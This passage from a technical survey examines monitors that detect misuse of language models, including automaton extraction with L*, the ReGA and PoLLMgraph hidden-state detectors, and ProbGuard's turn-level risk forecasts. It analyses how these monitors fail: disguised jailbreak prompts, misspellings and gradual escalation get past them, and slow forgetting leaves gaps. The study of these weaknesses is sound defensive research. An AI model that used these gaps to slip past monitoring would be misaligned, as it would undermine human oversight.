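4. If one cell goes with two different hypothesis states, some continuation must separate those two states. The method appends it to the sequences that led into the cell and runs the network on the results. If the network contradicts the hypothesis, L* gets a counterexample. If the network agrees with the hypothesis, the cell is too coarse, and the method splits it and starts the comparison again.
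5. If the comparison finishes without a conflict, the method accepts the hypothesis.

To split a cell, the method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points with a wide margin. Each of these splits adds one cell, however long the vectors are. The first split instead cuts along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, which can create about a thousand cells. The method starts with this larger split because a very coarse partition can lead it to accept wrong automata.

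Suppose a recurrent monitor follows the two-sensitive-turns rule. With a single cell, the comparison would stop after trying a and s, so it would accept the first hypothesis, which never raises an alarm. To prevent this, the user supplies one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start, and here the accepted one can be ss. L* then proposes the three-state automaton. The empty history puts the network in the single cell and the automaton in Calm, while s leaves the network in the same cell but moves the automaton to Watch. A further s raises an alarm from Watch but not from Calm, so the method runs the network on s and ss. The network raises an alarm only on ss, as the hypothesis predicts. The cell therefore groups states that the network treats differently, and the method splits it.

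Every counterexample is genuine because its label comes from the network itself. Mascherbauer and Aichernig prove that genuine counterexamples are enough to ensure that L* terminates when the language is regular, and that its result is no larger than the smallest correct automaton. For the result to be correct, the teacher must also never confirm a wrong hypothesis, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 method cannot guarantee this.

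The check could fail if the monitor forgets slowly, for example if it forgets a sensitive turn after thirty ordinary ones. The comparison tries s and then sa. If both hidden states fall into the same cell, it explores no further from sa and accepts an automaton that stays in Watch forever. The automaton would then omit a weakness that a patient attacker could use. A finer partition would reveal the forgetting only if the hidden state drifted into a new cell along the way.

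### Automaton sizes, times and errors

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer GRUs and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network. All the networks had reached 100% accuracy on their training data.

| Training language | Network, units per layer | Extracted automaton | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven standard test languages of up to 5 states | GRU, 100 | correct for all seven | under 2 seconds each |
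| Nine random languages of 10 states | GRU, 50 to 500 | 10 or 11 states for eight, 155 for one | up to the 30-second limit |
| Balanced parentheses | GRU and LSTM, 50 | correct to nesting depth 8 | 400-second limit |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | LSTM, 100 | 118 states | 400-second limit |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | GRU, 100 | 441 states | 400-second limit |
| Simple email addresses | LSTM, 100 | 134 states, almost useless | 178 seconds |

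On the random languages, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences on average, even when the sequences were 1,000 symbols long. The 1990s method of cutting each neuron's range in half did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks and often produced more than 60,000 states. In a wider set of 54 runs, the newer method produced an automaton for exactly the intended language in 36. In one run it stopped too early, with a two-state automaton for a language that needs five states.

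Balanced parentheses are not a regular language, since an automaton would need a new state for every level of nesting. L* produced a series of automata, each correct to one level deeper than the last, and would never have finished. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes another extraction method that handles such cases by limiting the number of states and the length of the queries.

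The large automata exposed errors in the networks. The email network had classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly, but within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It also accepted "5x.nem". The digit network accepted "aca11", although a valid sequence must contain all five digits. For this network, L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, and the method needed another 85 seconds to find the sequence showing that the network differed from it. The JSON network accepted two opening brackets followed by a comma and a closing bracket.

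For a misuse monitor, these counterexamples could be more useful than the automaton. A monitor may have a perfect test score and still miss a short pattern of turns that it should flag, and the search is good at finding such patterns. Someone would still have to decide which verdict is right, because the method only shows where the network and a simpler hypothesis disagree. The weakness of L* is that it doesn't tolerate noise. A few erratic verdicts can force it to add many states, as probably happened with the email network, whose 134-state automaton did little better than chance on the training data.

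An operator could also check hypotheses by random sampling, which needs no access to hidden states. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) draws

n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

random examples at the i-th equivalence query. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted automaton then disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of examples from the same source. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that takes 369 examples at the first query and 993 at the tenth. The method learns automata over trees, but the same argument works for sequences.

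The guarantee is weak when harmful cases are rare. If the network raises an alarm on fewer than 1% of sampled conversations, an automaton that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee. Weiss and colleagues saw a similar failure with balanced parentheses, which random strings seldom contain. Random sampling reached nesting depths of only 2 and 3, while their own method reached 8. An operator who relied on sampling would have to deliberately include many escalating conversations. Muskardin and Pill also treat the network as a black box in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, but they use the current hypothesis to help choose the test sequences.

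### Obstacles to extraction from transformers

The comparison in the 2018 method works only if the current hidden state and the next symbol determine the next hidden state. They do not in a transformer, so a single example from a cell does not show which cell comes next.

Researchers have tried two ways around this on small formal languages. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted an automaton from the imitation. The automaton agreed with the transformer on every test sequence when the transformer had learned the language perfectly, but the automata were large when the transformer had failed to learn it. One for binary numbers divisible by three had about 30 states, although three are enough. Zhang and colleagues take the size as a sign that transformers memorise sequences, but this automaton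 agreed with the transformer on only 69% of sequences and the imitation on only 65%, so the extra states may come from the imitation.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that the imitation is unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must compute the automaton's state in some form, even though it does so from the whole sequence at once. They applied the 2018 method to one-layer transformers with vectors of 16 numbers, using the vector just before the output layer as the hidden state, and recovered the intended machine in 19 of 21 runs.

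Two of those 19 successes are misleading. In two of three runs on Parity, the language of sequences with an odd number of ones, the method returned the textbook automaton. But the transformers followed that rule for only about 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance near the end of 100-symbol sequences. The check missed this because it used short sequences, on which the automaton matched the transformers. A similar check of a conversation monitor could approve an automaton that matches the monitor over five turns but not over fifty.

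A large vocabulary is another obstacle, because L* has to test every symbol in every state. With three states, two experiments and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table needs about 600,000 sequences instead of 11. Methods that read transitions from recorded text instead lack data on rare words. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, estimate that about half of the 20,317 distinct words in a dataset of 205,927 words occur no more than twice, which is too few times to show what a word does in each of several states. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) calls methods based on L* unsuitable for models of natural language.

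L* also needs yes-or-no answers, whereas a chat model outputs a probability for every possible next token. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) instead learns automata with probabilities, and applies this approach to the small language model GPT-2 with restrictions on what it may generate. To detect misuse, an operator could get yes-or-no answers from a classifier that decides whether each reply is harmful. But a chat model can reply differently to the same conversation on different runs, and the classifier makes mistakes. L* would treat the resulting inconsistencies as properties of the language it is learning.

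### Monitors that read one vector per turn

All three obstacles are smaller if the target is a small recurrent monitor instead of the chat model. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor, which reads one vector per turn and carries a fixed-size state through the conversation. With an alarm threshold, it gives a yes-or-no verdict, which is always the same for the same sequence of vectors. Its state has three layers of 2,048 numbers each, so cutting each number's range in half would give 2^6,144 cells, but the 2018 method could start with one cell and add others as conflicts required.

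The remaining difficulty is that L* needs a finite alphabet, while turn vectors vary continuously. An operator could sort recorded turns into, say, eight groups and represent each with a typical vector. A membership query would feed the monitor a sequence of these vectors and check whether it raises an alarm. An automaton with ten states would then have 80 transitions, which a person could read in an afternoon.

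This approach would avoid the shortage of data that affects Markov chains whose steps are turns, because L* can query the monitor on any sequence. But many of those sequences would not resemble real conversations. The monitor's outputs on them could be arbitrary, and L* would add states to reproduce them.

Grouping also loses information. Two turns in the same group may move the monitor to different states, but the automaton describes only the effects of the typical vectors. The operator would have to run real conversations through both the monitor and the automaton and count how often they disagree. Using more groups would probably reduce the disagreement but make the automaton larger and harder to read.

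Some monitors have no exact finite automaton even after grouping. Corll's formula is an example. If sensitive turns all score 0.4 in one category, ordinary turns score 0, and the bonuses are ignored, the score reaches the blocking threshold of 0.7 once two thirds of the turns are sensitive. After n ordinary turns, a user can therefore send 2n − 1 sensitive ones before the next one triggers a block. Each value of n needs its own state, just as each level of nesting does with parentheses. If a recurrent monitor had learned a similar rule, L* would produce an endless series of growing automata, each correct for slightly longer conversations. An operator could stop at, say, thirty turns, but the result would be a table of counts longer than the formula.

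If the automaton turned out small, the operator could run checks on it that are impractical on the network. A simple search through its states could show whether ordinary turns alone can ever cause an alarm, or whether any run of ordinary turns leads from Watch back to Calm. The answers would hold for the automaton in conversations of any length, but they might not hold for the network. The operator would still need to test the network on long conversations, where any slow forgetting would show.

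No one appears to have published an automaton extracted from a monitor of conversations with language models, so it is unknown whether such a monitor would yield ten readable states, as most of the random languages did, or a tangled automaton like the email network's. The closest work is *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning*, which learns automata from recurrent sequence classifiers and lists intrusion and malware detection among its motivating uses. Albrethsen and colleagues mention deterministic state machines only as future work, by which they mean hand-written rules that would run beside the network to reduce false alarms and leave an audit trail.

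## Clustering a language model's hidden states token by token

An analyst can ignore the tokens and record only how often a language model moves from one group of hidden states to another. This avoids working out what each of 100,000 tokens does in every state, but it gives a Markov chain rather than an automaton. The chain cannot reproduce a classifier's output on every sequence, but it can show which states are common in harmful text and which moves are rare in safe text.

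### The common recipe

The methods of this kind share five steps:

1. Run the model on example texts and record its hidden state at each token, at one layer or several.
2. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the recorded vectors vary most and keeps only each vector's position along those directions.
3. Sort the shortened vectors into groups, which become the abstract states.
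4. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
5. Use labelled examples to attach a value to each state or transition, such as the share of safe texts among all texts that fall into the state.

A new text then produces a sequence of abstract states, and the values along the sequence add up or average to a score.

There are three common ways to group the vectors. A grid divides the range of each remaining number into equal intervals, as Giles and colleagues did with small recurrent networks. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. A Gaussian mixture treats the vectors as coming from several overlapping clouds, which can differ in size and shape, and assigns each vector to the cloud it most probably came from.

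Kolen objected to the early extraction methods because nearby hidden states can lead to different behavior, and the same objection applies to all three. The researchers who use the recipe accept this because they want a useful warning signal, not a faithful copy of the model.

### Altered text and false statements

Song and colleagues built LUNA to find out whether the recipe works on large language models. LUNA tries to detect text in an unusual style (such as Shakespearean English), text with small changes meant to mislead a model, and false or faulty output, but not misuse. It scores the two kinds of altered text by transition probabilities, since unfamiliar text should cause unfamiliar transitions, and scores false output by the values of the states. When a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air, for example, the state at the word "denser" had a value of only 0.01,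 and LUNA flagged the answer.

Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on three models. Depending on the task, only 20% to 64% of the combinations gave transition probabilities that differed significantly between normal and abnormal text. Among the combinations that passed this test, AUROC averaged 0.55 to 0.70 by task. The best combination for each task reached 0.65 to 0.90, but choosing the best of so many results overstates how well a method would do on new data. The best settings ranged from 125 states to grids of 10 billion cells or more.

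*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on false statements. Its system, PoLLMgraph, reduces each hidden state to 1,024 numbers and sorts the results into 250 abstract states. One version fits one Markov chain to true answers and a second chain to false answers, then checks which chain makes a new answer's sequence of states more probable. If a move from one state to another is three times as common in false answers as in true ones, each occurrence triples the odds that the answer is false.

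A second version adds a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden causes behind the 250 abstract states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.88 across four models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for the plain chains and at most 0.67 for the other methods. On a second dataset, HaluEval, it scored 0.71 to 0.75. It worked well with only 82 labelled answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on HaluEval and tested it on TruthfulQA, the AUROC fell to 0.74 to 0.77.

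They attribute the success to following the model's state transitions over time. Their own formula gives reason to doubt this. To score an answer, they replace the probability of each hidden cause given the previous one with its probability given only the label y (true or false). The result simplifies to

Pr(y | o_1, ..., o_n) ∝ Pr(y) × product over t of [ sum over s of Pr(s | y) × Pr(o_t | s) ]

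where o_t is the abstract state at token t and s runs over the hidden causes. Each token contributes one factor, so shuffling the abstract states would leave the score unchanged. Their order matters only earlier, when the method fits the hidden Markov model. The plain chains do use order in scoring, and they did worse. Sparse data may be one reason, as 250 states allow 62,500 transitions for each label, while 82 answers of twenty tokens would supply only about 1,600.

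### How ReGA builds its states and score

LUNA and PoLLMgraph keep whatever varies most in the hidden states, and most of that variation is unrelated to safety. Wei and colleagues argue that this is why such methods need so many states in their finite-state models. Their system, ReGA, starts from texts chosen to contrast safe with harmful content and needs only 8 to 64 states.

By default, the contrast set has 640 texts: 256 safe prompts, 256 safe prompts with replies, 64 harmful prompts and 64 harmful prompts with replies. ReGA takes the hidden state at the model's middle layer. Wei and colleagues reason that early layers contain only basic features, while in late layers the refusal decision may already be fixed. In their tests, AUROC on prompts averaged 0.975 at the middle layer, 0.930 at the last and 0.632 at the first.

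PCA on the 640 vectors gives eight directions, r_1 to r_8. If h(x) is the hidden state after the text x, ReGA replaces its thousands of numbers with eight:

s(x) = (r_1 · h(x), ..., r_8 · h(x))

PCA finds the directions in which the texts differ most. It does not use the labels, so harmfulness may not be one of those directions. The safe texts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful requests, so the two halves also differ in subject and phrasing.

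K-means then sorts the 640 shortened vectors into 32 states, about twenty texts per state. The safety value of state i is

u(i) = safe texts in state i / all texts in state i

Since 512 of the 640 texts are safe, a state with an average mix has a value of 0.8, not 0.5. If a state has twenty texts, moving one changes its value by about 0.05.

For the transitions, ReGA goes through the safe texts token by token, assigns the hidden state at each token to the nearest of the 32 centres, and counts the moves:

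T(i, j) = moves from i to j in safe texts / all moves out of i in safe texts

Harmful texts play no part in this table. A low value means that safe text rarely makes the move, which Wei and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself. If a, b and c are the states at the last three tokens of a new text, its score is

p = u(a) + u(b) + u(c) + T(a, b) + T(b, c)

The maximum is 5, and higher is safer. An operator can use a longer ending of m states, which contributes m safety values and m − 1 transition probabilities.

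ReGA flags a text if its score is below a threshold, and Wei and colleagues suggest two possible thresholds. The accuracy threshold is the one that classifies the most texts in the contrast set correctly. The lenient threshold is the lowest score of any safe text in that set, so none of the set's safe texts are flagged.

### A request traced through its states

Wei and colleagues print several traces for the model Vicuna, using the last five tokens instead of three. The maximum is then 9, the accuracy threshold is 5.34 and the lenient one 5.27. A plain request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities ends like this:

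| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Safety value | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the move into it | | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The safety values add up to 3.00 and the transition probabilities to 1.77. The total of 4.77 is below both thresholds, so ReGA flags the request.

The last move is from state 24 to itself, and its probability is 0.00 because safe texts almost never stay in state 24. The transition score therefore penalises the text for being in a harmful region as well as for entering it. The penalty for being there repeats information already in the safety values.

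A harmless question about singing a song without drawing attention includes two rare transitions, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, but its states have safe enough values, from 0.80 to 0.92, to keep its score above the threshold. In another trace, a request for help with human trafficking, disguised as a simulation game, passes through states with an average value of 0.80, the same as the share of safe texts in the contrast set. ReGA flags this request because low transition probabilities bring its score down to 5.0.

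### Open and disguised requests

Across six models of about 7 billion parameters, AUROC averaged 0.975 on prompts and 0.985 on what Wei and colleagues call conversations. The test texts were new but came from the same datasets as the contrast set, Alpaca and AdvBench. AUROC on prompts ranged from 0.890 for Koala, a weak early chat model, to 0.998 for Qwen and Mistral. Versions of Vicuna, Llama and Qwen with 13 or 14 billion parameters all scored at least 0.98.

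Other datasets give a better idea of what an operator could expect:

| Test texts | Accuracy threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts from other datasets, flagged | 87% | 83% |
| Ordinary texts from other datasets, wrongly flagged | 3% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts in technical terms, flagged | 40% | 32% |
| Harmful prompts with misspellings, flagged | 40% | 29% |
| Harmful prompts with role-playing, flagged | 48% | 38% |
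| WildJailbreak, a set of complex disguised prompts, flagged | 14% | 9% |
| Average over the four kinds of disguise | 35% | 27% |

ReGA transfers well to openly harmful requests from other sources, with few false alarms, but it misses most disguised ones. Its average detection rate over the four kinds of disguised prompt was highest for Llama, at 51% with either threshold, and was 7% for Koala. On WildJailbreak, it caught only 1% of prompts to Koala or Baichuan. Wei and colleagues conclude that ReGA detects disguised prompts "to a notable extent", but concede that the result on WildJailbreak is relatively weak.

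The failure on misspellings is especially notable because a person would still recognise most of those requests. ReGA's detection rate also varied with the type of harm. On one benchmark, it caught 76% of unsafe requests on inappropriate topics and 72% of those for hate speech, but only 47% of those for help with crimes and 36% of those for advice that a model is not qualified to give. Of these categories, help with crimes is the closest to the misuse that people seek through gradual escalation. The individual messages in a gradual escalation would probably be even harder to detect, since a disguised prompt at least contains the whole request.

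### Harm or wording

This pattern may arise because the clusters reflect how people phrase harmful requests in datasets more than they reflect harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) tested this for simple classifiers on hidden states. Zeming Wei, the first author of the ReGA paper, is a co-first author of this one.

The researchers trained the classifiers on Alpaca and AdvBench, the same two sources, and got at least 99% accuracy on three models. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts to keep the phrasing but remove the harm, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. Accuracy fell to 21–26%, with the classifiers labeling the rest of these harmless requests harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 83% and nearly 100%. On the original data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost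 as well as the classifiers that used hidden states.

These experiments did not include ReGA, whose clusters may be less sensitive to phrasing. ReGA flagged 87% of harmful texts from other datasets, while most of the classifiers in the study did far worse on new harmful data. But when the study plotted hidden states along their principal components, the kind of space in which ReGA forms its clusters, the harmful prompts lay together with their harmless rewrites. Choosing the middle layer would not obviously help either. In a test with different training data, middle-layer classifiers recognised only 32% to 46% of AdvBench, about the same as last-layer classifiers. Running ReGA on the harmless rewrites would be an easy way to find out whether it is also too sensitive to phrasing. It correctly handled the question about singing a song, but that is only one example of this kind.

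### What the transitions add

If ReGA's strength is that it follows the model from state to state, then the transitions should improve on the states alone. Wei and colleagues measured the AUROC of each part:

| Part of the score | Prompts | One prompt with its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety values of the states | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| Both | 0.975 | 0.985 |

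The combination is better on average, but on prompts to Qwen the states alone reached 1.000 and the combination 0.998. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the order of the states, because a transition probability estimated from safe text is low whenever the second state is rare in safe text, regardless of order. Replacing that probability with each state's frequency in safe text would separate the effect of order from the effect of rarity.

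The number of states made little difference on this test. ReGA scored 0.988 on prompts to Vicuna with two PCA directions and eight states, and 0.992 with the default eight directions and 32 states. This supports the claim that a small model is enough, but also suggests that Alpaca and AdvBench are easy to tell apart.

Wei and colleagues then compared ReGA with four other detectors. The neural classifier is a small network trained on the same hidden states. The universal chain follows LUNA's approach. The judge is the protected model, asked whether the input is safe, and the perplexity filter flags text to which the model assigns low probability. Paired figures are for the accuracy threshold and the lenient threshold.

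| Detector | Harmful prompts from HarmBench flagged | Real chat prompts wrongly flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural classifier | 56% / 28% | 1% / 0% | 0.01 |
| Universal chain | 21% / 2% | 13% / 5% | 0.01 |
| Judge | 50% | 36% | 2.86 |
| Perplexity filter | 4% | 11% | 0.01 |
| ReGA | 81% / 74% | 3% / 2% | 0.01 |

ReGA is clearly better at detection than the universal chain, which supports the decision to look only at safety. The universal chain was just as fast and took slightly less time to train (34 seconds against 42), so using fewer states improved detection here but didn't reduce computing time.

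ReGA's lead over the neural classifier is less certain. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's inability to model transitions. But ReGA also flags more harmless prompts, so part of its lead may come from a stricter threshold. A network trained on 640 examples can also rank new texts well but have a badly placed threshold. AUROC would have avoided both problems, but the comparison reports only detection and false alarms at fixed thresholds.

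The judge's results depended heavily on the model. Baichuan flagged none of the harmful prompts. Koala flagged 99% of them, but also 69% of the real chat prompts. Newer models are much better judges. When Wang and colleagues asked versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 the same kind of question, the models flagged at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and at most 0.2% of ordinary instructions. An operator with a recent model would therefore choose ReGA mainly for its speed.

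ReGA has the advantage of speed, because the protected model has already computed the hidden states and ReGA adds only a few multiplications and a table lookup. Simpler monitors share this advantage. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares text monitors with probes on hidden states, and finds that the text monitors detect more overall, while the probes stay competitive and add much less computation.

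### What a cluster means

Readability is the other main argument for ReGA. A neural classifier outputs a number with no explanation, whereas a ReGA trace shows an operator that the request for a script moved from state 8 to state 24, that safe texts make up only 12% of state 24, and that the move is rare in safe text. However, Wei and colleagues admit that the meaning of a cluster "may not be directly human-readable". The method doesn't explain what the texts in state 24 have in common. An operator could read the twenty or so texts behind a typical state, but they might share a sentence pattern rather than a danger.

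Each state in the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted corresponded to what the network would do next, whereas a ReGA state has only a location and a percentage. An operator who just needs a score at each token doesn't have to sort the hidden states. *TrajGuard*, for example, computes a continuous score from their position relative to harmless and harmful regions. Another option is to build the states into the model. Tamkin and Taufeeque (2023), in *Codebook Features*, fine-tuned networks so that their hidden states became sums of a few vectors from a fixed list, but this requires changing the model.

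It is also hard to tell whether clusters reflect anything that the model has learned, because k-means returns clusters and a transition table for any set of vectors. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, checked this on small transformers trained on sequences from a known hidden Markov model with four states. K-means sorted their hidden states into four clusters, and X compared the counted transitions with the true ones. The table gives the average divergence between them (0 would be a perfect match):

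| How clearly the tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Trained network, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Clustering recovered the transitions well when the tokens made the state obvious, but it worked almost as well on an untrained network, because the structure was already in the input. Training helped when the tokens gave partial evidence of the state. When they gave hardly any, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels, even though the network predicted the next token almost as well as the true model could.

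These networks had two layers and used an artificial language, so the numbers do not carry over to chat models, but the conditions resemble the detection problem. The wording of an openly harmful request reveals its aim, so clusters can separate such requests from ordinary ones without any deep representation of harm. Clustering failed in these networks when the words revealed little, as they do when a user escalates gradually. ReGA's fall from 87% on open requests to 35% on disguised ones fits this pattern.

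### From one exchange to a conversation

ReGA's results don't measure drift across turns, because each of its "conversations" is a single exchange. ReGA scores the prompt alone and the prompt with its reply, and gives the exchange the lower of the two scores. In the printed example of a harmful conversation, the reply only agrees to help and repeats the request. If the other replies are similar, the AUROC of 0.985 largely measures how well ReGA detects a harmful request that appears twice.

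An operator could still run ReGA on the whole history after every turn of a longer conversation. But its clusters and transition probabilities come from single prompts and single exchanges, and no test shows where the hidden states of a long conversation would fall among those clusters. False alarms would also add up. At the lenient threshold, ReGA wrongly flags 2% of real exchanges, so if the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about a third of twenty-turn conversations at least once.

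The score itself uses only the last three tokens. Suppose the turns of a conversation end in states with safety values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. After the fourth turn, ReGA would score the ending the same as if every earlier turn had ended at 0.6, so it would miss the steady decline. To represent that decline, the chain would have to move from turn to turn instead of from token to token.

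## Markov models whose steps are whole turns

A Markov chain that moves once per turn can forecast an unsafe reply before the model writes it. A person can also read the chain's transition table, question an entry and correct it. These are the strongest arguments for using discrete states.

### A forecast with four states

Suppose every turn is in one of four states. An ordinary turn (O) has nothing to do with a dangerous subject. In a sensitive turn (S), the subject is dangerous but the questions are general. In a detail-seeking turn (D), the user asks for specifics that would help someone cause harm, and in an unsafe turn (U) the model provides them. The transition probabilities here are invented:

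| Current state | O next | S next | D next | U next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The conversation never leaves U, because the user keeps the information whatever the model writes next. *TAF-MED* (2026) examines how models answer people who say they intend to treat themselves. Of 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 returned to safe replies at turn 3, but by then the user already had the guidance.

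Let h_k(x) be the chance of reaching U within k turns from state x. It follows from the chances for one turn fewer:

h_k(x) = sum over y of P(x, y) × h_(k−1)(y)

where P(x, y) is the table entry for the move from x to y, h_0 is 1 for U, and h_0 is 0 for the other states. For D and three turns, this gives 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.486.

| Turns ahead | From O | From S | From D |
|---|---|---|---|
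| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.114 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.291 | 0.631 |

If the operator sets a limit of 0.4 on the three-turn chance, the alarm goes off at D. Every route to U passes through D, so in this chain the alarm always comes at least one turn before the first unsafe reply.

The early alarm produces false positives, because a conversation in D is as likely to go back to S as to reach U. About 26% of conversations that start in O reach D within ten turns, but only 12% reach U. A limit of 0.1 would move the alarm to S, and 65% of conversations would then trigger it within ten turns.

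Any limit between 0.114 and 0.486 produces the same monitor. The transition probabilities help the operator decide which states should raise an alarm, but the monitor then only has to check whether the current turn is D. If it recognises D from the latest message alone, it is a per-turn filter with a well-chosen threshold and will miss an escalation in which no single message looks like D. A chain over turns can improve on a per-turn filter only if its states contain information about earlier turns.

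The forecast also needs either a fixed number of turns or a state for the end of the conversation, because if this chain runs forever, it is certain to reach U, even from O. If there is an end state and the user leaves with probability 0.2 before each new turn, the chance of ever reaching U is 0.03 from O, 0.12 from S and 0.39 from D.

### How ProbGuard builds its chain

ProbGuard, by Wang and Wei, uses this kind of forecast to monitor AI agents. It tracks an agent's actions and surroundings, not its hidden states or a chat with a user. A domain expert first chooses a few true-or-false statements, called predicates. For a household robot, these might be that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that it has been away longer than a time limit. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so three predicates give at most eight states. The third predicate also adds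 some history to the state, since a snapshot of the kitchen would not show how long the agent has been gone.

ProbGuard then counts moves between states in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible:

P(i, j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, n_i is the number of all moves out of i, and k_i is the number of possible next states. With 184 recorded moves and three possible next states, a move that never occurred in the recordings gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.

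Some safety rules have deadlines, such as a traffic rule that a car must start within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. For these rules, ProbGuard runs a finite automaton alongside the chain. The automaton starts a countdown when the rule begins to apply, returns to idle if the car moves in time, and otherwise enters a violation state that it never leaves. The combined state pairs the car's situation with the position of the countdown. The same construction could give a conversation monitor some memory, for example by pairing the four states above with an automaton that counts sensitive turns.

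While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the safety rule, the current state and the risky move.

### Warning times, false alarms and costs

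Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and on household tasks. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven driving scenarios:

| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe drives wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
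| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that flagged every safe drive. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, which is too late for a human driver to react, though perhaps not for software.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini:

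| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5. A chat operator could likewise pass a forecast to the model instead of ending the conversation, so false alarms would do less harm. But the household agent was not trying to cause harm, and a user who escalates on purpose can change course after a cautious reply.

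Computing a forecast takes 430 milliseconds on average, but ProbGuard can compute the forecasts for all states in advance. A decision then takes 5 to 8 milliseconds with a small set of states and less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. An expert has to choose the predicates for each new domain, and each domain took about 200 to 250 lines of code.

With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard can guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for this, and the driving scenarios would need between 185 and 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. Wang and Wei recorded 30 runs per task or scenario, too few for either guarantee, to test whether the warnings are useful with little data. The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the predicates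 leave out something important, more data will not correct the error.

Even an error of 0.1 would matter in the four-state example, because an estimate of 0.486 at D would then be compatible with a true value of 0.39, below the limit of 0.4. The operator would need about 320 visits to D to estimate the 0.3 probability of moving from D to U to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If one conversation in a thousand reaches D, that means collecting roughly 320,000 conversations. Adding attack conversations to the data would help, but if they start in ordinary turns and escalate more often than real conversations do, the chain will overestimate the risk from O and S.

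### Forecasts in real dialogues

Markov chains over turns have predicted how language models behave in long conversations, at least on average. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeatedly told them to think again. Their chain has two states, right and wrong. If a right answer turns wrong with probability p on each turn and a wrong one turns right with probability q, accuracy settles at q / (p + q). With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, it settles at one third, whatever the starting accuracy.

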